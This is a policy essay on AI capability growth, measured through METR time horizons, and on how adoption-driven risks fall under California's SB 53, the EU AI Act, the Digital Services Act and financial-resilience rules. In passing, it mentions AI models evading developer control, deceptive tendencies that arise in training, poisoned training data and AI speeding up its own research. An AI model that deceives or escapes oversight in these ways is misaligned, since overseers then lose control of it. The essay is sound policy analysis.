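METR, an organization that evaluates AI, measures what AI can do by comparing it with people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. Researchers time skilled people on many tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to the agent. If it finishes nearly all the 20-minute tasks, half of the five-hour ones and almost none that take a week, its time horizon is five hours. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length refers to human working time, so the agent may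 finish much sooner.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about 50 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. If this continued, the longest horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

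The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow, the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

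Measurements of single models are also imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January guess, but it comes from a different set of tasks, so it doesn't show which view was right.

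Equal multiples of the time horizon need not be equally difficult to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Recent gains may therefore represent more progress than the same multiples did a few years ago.

A long time horizon on test tasks may be a poor predictor of performance on ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the measured acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. METR also had models design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*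 (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimated 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, an estimated horizon of ten hours would mean about 18 minutes of real work. Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the real tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as "three days of anybody's job".

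The limit on adoption is therefore rising very fast for work that a computer can check, and probably more slowly for work that depends on judgment. AI that could do only checkable work could still displace many programmers, but it could not replace many people in government or do most of what managers do.

Adoption-driven risk is harder to separate from capability-driven risk because more capable models give adoption more room to grow. The share of American businesses that use AI grew from about 18% to about 25% in the past year, while time horizons grew roughly tenfold. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a longer horizon doesn't mean that AI can do proportionally more of the economy's work. But most firms are probably using a shrinking part of what the models can do. If every developer stopped today, adoption would have more room left to grow than if they had stopped a year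 ago.

### Does slow diffusion leave enough time?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they cite a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

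"AI as Normal Technology" attributes much of the delay in adopting AI to safety concerns. Its example is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't spotted the infection. These failures are a good reason for hospitals to be cautious, but some hospitals were using the tool before the failures were known.

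The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most careful users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

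Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives a much lower figure for doctors. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. A majority used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The surveys asked different questions, and neither shows how often a doctor changed a decision because of AI.

How AI reaches doctors may matter more than how many of them use it. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool can record how often the tool fails, but nobody keeps such a record when doctors consult a chatbot on their own, often without telling their employer. Cautious institutions also slow adoption only when they are the ones deciding whether to use AI.

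Data on working hours suggest that "decades" may be too long. Generative AI accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of American working hours in August 2024 and for 6.3% in May 2026. Measured from the higher 2024 figure, use is doubling about every two years and would reach half of all hours by around 2032. Measured from the lower figure, it would get there before the end of 2027. Both dates are probably too early, because the two estimates used different methods and adoption usually slows as it spreads. Hours of use also don't measure how much people depend on AI. Still, the figures suggest that AI will reach most offices before 2050.

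Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance is conditional. They write that regulating safety could be harder if adoption were too rapid for regulators to act in time, and they call the rate of adoption "a key metric to track". They had seen no such rapid adoption in consequential tasks by 2025. They add in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

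More time helps much more with some of the four cases than with others. It directly reduces the harm from displacement, because the queue for retraining stays shorter. It helps less with herding, because trading in the simulations looked normal until the crash. Time is useful only if people can see what they need to fix, or if they prepare for failures they can't foresee.

Narayanan and Kapoor call that kind of preparation *resilience*, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They first recommended it mainly for potentially catastrophic risks, and they concede in their guide that they should have been clearer about its role in "more diffuse risks". They also write there that AI's social impacts in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if only today's capabilities spread. This fits badly with the premise that wide use does limited harm, because we can't be confident that society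 will recover from effects we can't predict.

### Risks with few users, and adoption that protects

Not every catastrophic risk depends on wide adoption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explain that slow diffusion supports only their forecast about jobs, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. A terrorist can use a model without reorganising a company or retraining its staff, so the barriers that slow an insurer's adoption of AI offer no protection against terrorists.

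Adoption by a few powerful organisations can also matter more than adoption by everyone else. The AI Futures Project considers AI laboratories, governments and militaries the most important adopters. A laboratory knows how to use its own models and faces little regulation, so it can start using a new one immediately. If the new model speeds up its research, the next one arrives sooner and speeds up research again.

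AI use within one company may already be speeding up frontier progress. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities are advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in October. If the estimate for Anthropic is right, the frontier could keep accelerating even if no more businesses adopted AI.

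Wide adoption can also make people safer. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unexpected inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because a company can examine its own systems more closely than an intruder can. Language models could help defenders in the same way. The risk of cyberattacks would then fall as adoption rises (∂R/∂a < 0 in the risk function R(c, a)), because each defender that adopts AI leaves attackers with one fewer target.

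Defenders have not always kept up. When computer worms first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to be disruptive too, and consider schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies especially exposed. A high average adoption rate would do little to protect them if the defenders using AI were mostly banks and technology companies.

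The protection also depends on applications using a variety of models. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that confining advanced AI to a few companies would leave many applications relying on the same model and sharing its weaknesses. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A policy meant to contain a capability-driven risk could therefore make it more likely that many applications fail at once.

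Suppose attackers already have AI, and 300 of 1,000 hospitals use it to find and repair flaws in their systems. The other 700 are easy targets. If 600 more hospitals adopt it, only 100 easy targets remain, and break-ins become much rarer. But if all 900 use the same tool and it misses the same flaw in each, an attacker who finds that flaw can break into all 900 on the same day.

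## Laws and measures that respond to adoption

A law on dangerous AI might not apply to a catastrophe such as one flaw in a shared tool shutting down 900 hospitals. That depends on how the law defines the danger and which companies it covers. California's main AI safety law covers only frontier models, the EU's AI Act uses both capability and reach, and the EU's Digital Services Act uses only the number of users.

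### A single incident and a frontier model

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. Under the law, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk must involve "a single incident" that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations.

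The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, its actions must amount to a cyberattack or be something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

SB 53's definition of a catastrophe sets a low threshold of fifty people but limits which causes count. Suppose a frontier model miscalculates drug doses in a thousand hospitals on the same day and 500 patients die. This is a single incident with ten times the necessary deaths, but SB 53 probably doesn't cover it, because a miscalculation is not a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape, and would be unlikely to count as murder if a pharmacist had made it. The definition also excludes harm that builds up over decades, as it did with leaded petrol,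 because the harm must come from a single incident.

None of the duties in SB 53 depends on how many people use a model. Frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

AGORA's copy of the law includes the legislators' finding that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which might require another law. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the aim is to keep them focused on the frontier. If the threshold rises, an older model that thousands of firms still rely on could no longer be covered by the law.

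### How the EU AI Act combines capability and reach

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, based on the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII.

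Five of these criteria describe the model: its number of parameters, training data, computation used in training, types of input and output, and performance on tests. The other two concern its reach. One is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no threshold. The other is a high impact on the EU market, which the Commission must presume once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. That threshold is only about one in 3,000 of the EU's roughly 30 million businesses.

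Reaching 10,000 business users doesn't automatically put a model in the class, because the Commission weighs all the criteria together. But wide use could apparently qualify a model that is not among the most advanced. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* supports this reading, since under it a model should qualify through its capabilities or through a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach".

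By contrast, the Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider several meanings of "specific". They prefer a loose one, which covers any risk from abilities that advanced models have, even if ordinary models have them too. But they conclude that a stricter one prevails, under which a risk is systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models.

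On that reading, the more purely a risk depends on adoption, the less likely the Act is to cover it. For example, a market crash would easily have the "significant impact on the Union market" that the definition also requires. But simple programs can also cause a crash by herding, so the risk isn't specific to advanced models.

Hacker and colleagues also point out that a model can lose its systemic-risk status when better ones appear, even though the same customers still depend on it. They propose defining systemic risk broadly and stating separately which developers have extra duties. Lawmakers could then exempt small companies to save them money without implying that their models are harmless.

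Developers can show compliance by following a July 2025 code of practice. It specifies four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider other risks, but Hacker and colleagues expect those four to get most of the attention.

### Duties that depend on the number of users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess and reduce systemic risks in four areas: illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and public health and the protection of minors. A service stays covered even if rivals have better technology. This is one reason Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does.

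On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 2026). The Commission called it a "hybrid service" because it answers users' prompts partly by searching the web (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026).

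ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). OpenAI must now assess the risks of the search function, reduce them, pay for independent audits and give outsiders access to data. The deadline is January 2027 according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, although Stanciuc gave the end of November.

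Counting users works well for a chatbot that might influence public opinion, but less well for a model built into other organisations' software. A thousand hospitals could depend on the same dosing system without it coming near 45 million users, because patients never log in to it.

Palumbo's *What makes a risk "systemic"?* explains that the EU's court has also interpreted the DSA's systemic risks as large-scale risks to society and rejected comparisons with finance. A chatbot that shifts an election fits this interpretation better than a failure that spreads from one company to the next.

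The table applies the three laws to the four cases. The entries are interpretations of the legal texts, and a court could disagree with some of them.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated failure | Rarely. An ordinary malfunction is not one of the listed causes | Possibly, if the fault is specific to advanced models | Possibly, if a very large service spreads false health advice, for example |
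| Herding | No. Selling shares is not one of the listed causes | Probably not. Simple programs can herd too | No |
| Displacement | No. There is no single incident | Unclear. Better models can do more jobs, but the code does not specify job losses | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | No. People hand over control willingly | Partly. The code covers manipulation and loss of control | Partly. It covers elections and public debate, but not lost wages or tax revenue |

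Other laws may work better for some of these cases. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and a government worried about job displacement could use employment law or the tax on automated jobs.

### Regulating developers instead of models or uses

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that regulation should mainly target large AI developers, because rules about models quickly go out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took far less than 10^26 operations to train. It performed well partly because it spent longer on each answer, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't measure.

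Rules about uses have the opposite problem, because they burden a huge number of people. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions that affect access to jobs and services. An employer that advertises a vacancy on social media might need both, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan give this example about a small business, but they also say the bill exempted small businesses that use AI, so it applies to larger employers instead. They also argue that some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive, arise during training and that users can't detect them.

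Their alternative would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare AI developers to banks, where a safe product can become risky overnight if the firm's procedures fail. A drug that has left the factory, by contrast, doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does next. Supervising the company would also cover weak security and sabotage by employees, which rules about models can miss. They leave open how strict the regime should be, which could range from regular disclosures to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face.

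The proposal is about frontier developers, but it also covers risks that come from wide adoption. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare widely used AI systems to large financial institutions. If someone tampered with the training data of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, systems across the economy could malfunction, even if the model itself had no catastrophic abilities. Inspectors at the developer could look for such weaknesses, so the proposal would help with correlated failures that start in one company.

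It would do much less about risks that no single developer causes. Suppose three developers pass every inspection, but their models all misread the same news and their customers sell at the same time. Each developer could truthfully report that its model worked as intended. Job losses also depend on decisions by thousands of employers. A company that spends little on research but supplies a downloadable model to hospitals would fall below the $1 billion threshold.

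Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the proposal leaves a gap for models behind the frontier and say they have no "very good answer" for it, though they are thinking mainly of malicious users.

Bank regulation offers a model for filling part of the gap. After the 2008 crisis, the EU kept supervising individual banks but also set up a board to watch for risks to the whole financial system. An AI regulator could similarly ask each large developer how many hospitals, banks and government offices depend on its models, and add up the answers. But it would also need some authority over those customers to act on the total.

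### Critical suppliers and working fallbacks

A bank can test its own AI system, but it can't see how many of its rivals rely on the same supplier. Britain's *critical third parties* regime addresses this problem. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury may designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and regulators can then supervise that supplier directly. Shelby (2026) writes in *The AI Resilience Gap* that commentators expect major AI and cloud companies to be among those designated. The EU has had a similar system for financial firms' technology suppliers since January 2025.

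Supervision can make a supplier's failure less likely or shorter, but it doesn't reduce the number of banks that rely on the supplier. British rules therefore also require financial firms to prepare for such failures. A firm must identify its important services, set the maximum disruption it can tolerate for each, and show that it could stay within those limits in a severe but plausible scenario.

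Suppose a bank decides that it can't stop payments for more than a day, but the AI system that checks them for fraud might be down for three. The bank needs a fallback, such as a simpler program or trained staff. If the system checks 100,000 payments a day and 50 employees can each check 100, the employees can handle 5% of the total. The bank must decide in advance which payments can't wait, and practise using the fallback.

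A fallback helps only if someone notices the failure. Shelby gives the example of a model that scores loan applications and becomes less accurate as the bank takes on a new type of customer. The model still answers every request on time, so the bank doesn't breach its limit on outages. Shelby therefore recommends that firms also monitor whether the answers are correct and set a level of error at which they will treat the service as failed.

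These rules apply only to finance, so they would not have helped the tax office that let its trained staff go. The same duty to keep a rehearsed fallback would make sense there too.

### Monitoring concentration

Regulators need to know which suppliers are critical before they can supervise them. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) summarises what authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation said they track. Most collect data on AI adoption, usually through surveys, but they define AI differently and often let firms decline to answer. Few collect data on whether AI makes markets move together, which they would need to detect herding.

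The report proposes indicators of how critical a supplier's service is, how concentrated the market is, how easily customers could switch, and how much the whole system depends on the supplier. A supplier can score high on one indicator and low on another. If 60 of 100 banks use the same supplier to summarise meetings, its market share is high but a failure would be only a nuisance. If only 20 banks use it, but they approve payments with it and would need six months to switch, a failure could be much worse.

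Monitoring doesn't reduce risk by itself, but it can help regulators decide when to designate a supplier or require different automatic selling rules. For now, they might get the warning late. However, the Financial Stability Board found that financial firms were adopting generative AI cautiously, with apparently little use in critical functions.

In June 2026 the board consulted on 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. Four cover a firm's overall governance of AI, and six cover how it chooses, tests and oversees each use. These ten practices address the risks inside each firm rather than the risk the firms create together, so a hundred funds could follow all ten and still sell the same shares within an hour.

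### Staged deployment and early retraining

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) recommends that companies release frontier systems in stages, so that others have time to observe how people use them and to prepare. A health service could introduce an AI dosing system in the same way, first in 10 hospitals, then 100, then 1,000.

Suppose the system recommends a dangerous dose once in 50,000 times, and each hospital gives 1,000 doses a day. The first ten hospitals would see an error about once every five days, which should be enough to discover the fault. If all thousand hospitals started together, there would be 20 errors a day. But the trial wouldn't reveal a fault with a very rare trigger, or show what happens when hundreds of hospitals need help at once. It would also miss a slow loss of skill if each stage lasted only a few months.

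Retraining capacity helps most if it exists before displaced workers need it. In Levy Yeyati's model, doubling the number of people the economy can retrain each year would cut the average wait in a queue of ten million people from nearly four years to about two. Bernardi and colleagues similarly argue that a major disruption to the labour market could lead to instability that is harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

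If the job losses never come, the government will have paid for empty classrooms. It could limit the waste by agreeing with colleges in advance on courses that start only if layoffs in exposed occupations pass a set level. Colleges would still need enough instructors ready to teach at short notice.

### Adapting society instead of restricting AI

Bernardi and colleagues organise such measures around a chain of five steps from an AI system to its consequences: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. "Diffusion" here means that people can get the system, not that they have adopted it. Most proposals for managing advanced AI try to change what companies develop or who can get it. *Adaptation* reduces the harm that follows without changing either.

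Adaptation can work at three points. *Avoidance* makes a harmful use less likely, *defence* makes that use less likely to cause initial harm, and *remedy* limits the damage afterwards.

One of their examples, in which institutions come to rely on AI for important decisions, closely resembles gradual disempowerment. If a welfare agency let AI decide who receives disability benefits, the first harm would be that nobody effectively oversaw the decisions. Later, people would wrongly lose their income, and the agency might become unable to change how it works.

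| | Bernardi and colleagues' suggestion | At the welfare agency |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Limit automation until systems have proved trustworthy | Run trials, as for a new medicine, before AI decides any claims |
| Defence | Require human oversight, audits and protection for whistleblowers | Have a person approve every refusal, and have auditors recheck a sample |
| Remedy | Remove harmful AI decision-makers and share incident reports | Withdraw the system, and compare errors with other agencies |

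Human approval is a weak defence if officials accept nearly everything the system recommends. An agency that wants the option of withdrawing its AI also has to keep staff trained to do the work. Bernardi and colleagues present their suggestions to demonstrate the framework and don't claim that each would work.

The framework suits misuse better than ordinary adoption in one respect. Measures against phishing can stop criminals without affecting anyone else's use of AI. At the welfare agency, the same use of AI creates the danger and speeds up payments, so avoidance means giving up some of the benefit.

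Adaptation is a cycle in which people assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to keep doing this "resilience". They note that measures against smoking took decades even after its effects were widely understood. Repeating the cycle can ease the Collingridge dilemma, but only if people learn and respond before a technology becomes too entrenched to change.

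### The case against acting on adoption

Slowing adoption deprives people of AI's benefits, which can be large. Suppose a dosing system prevents two deaths a year in each of 1,000 hospitals but has a 1% chance each year of a shared fault that kills 20,000 people. It would prevent 2,000 deaths a year and cause 200 on average. If the hospitals waited a year while engineers removed the fault completely, the delay would lead to an average of 1,800 more deaths than immediate adoption. The fix would then prevent an average of 200 deaths a year, so it would take nine years to make up for the delay.

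Many responses to adoption don't require delaying it. A fallback that halved the deaths from a shared fault would save 100 lives a year on average while every hospital kept using the system. The expected number of deaths leaves out the extra harm a fault does when it strikes every hospital at once.

Rules about how AI is used can unintentionally discourage adoption. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a general-purpose technology brings most of its benefits through widespread experimentation, and that heavy paperwork moves decisions about AI to senior managers. Europe's experience gives their argument some support. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledges that the burden of complying with the AI Act was "heavier than expected", partly because technical standards were late. The reform postponed the main rules for high-risk uses, to December 2027 and August 2028 according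 to Shelby. This is a reason to keep rules about uses narrow and to finish the standards before the rules take effect.

Another objection is that adoption is poorly measured. Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from about a quarter to more than two thirds, and the Financial Stability Board found that authorities struggle to agree on definitions and to judge which AI services are critical. A legal limit on national adoption would therefore be almost meaningless. But a law that places duties on individual companies can use their own records, as the DSA does with user numbers. These records don't show how well customers could cope without the service, so regulators would still have to ask the customers.

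Regulation can also protect established companies. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion and 20% for one with $50 million. High thresholds for users, revenue or research spending exempt the smaller company. The AI Act's figure of 10,000 business users is much lower, so a young company could reach it quickly.

Even with a high threshold, official status as a "critical" supplier might also attract customers to the largest companies. Customers may see the status as a sign of quality, or expect the government to rescue the company if it gets into trouble. A failure at one of these companies would then affect more customers at once. Regulators could counter this by requiring critical suppliers to make it easy for customers to switch.

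Finally, companies may move to countries with weaker rules. Bernardi and colleagues expect some permissive countries to remain even if others require safeguards. A developer can train a model almost anywhere, but to avoid a rule about European users, it would have to stop serving them. OpenAI would lose 159 million users of ChatGPT's search function. Still, companies sometimes withhold products, so Europeans can go without them for a while. In 2023, Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU five months later than in the United States.

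This reply is weaker for job displacement. An employer that faces a tax on automated jobs can move its call centre abroad and automate it there. The local workers then still lose their jobs, and the government collects no tax. Publicly funded retraining gives employers no reason to leave.
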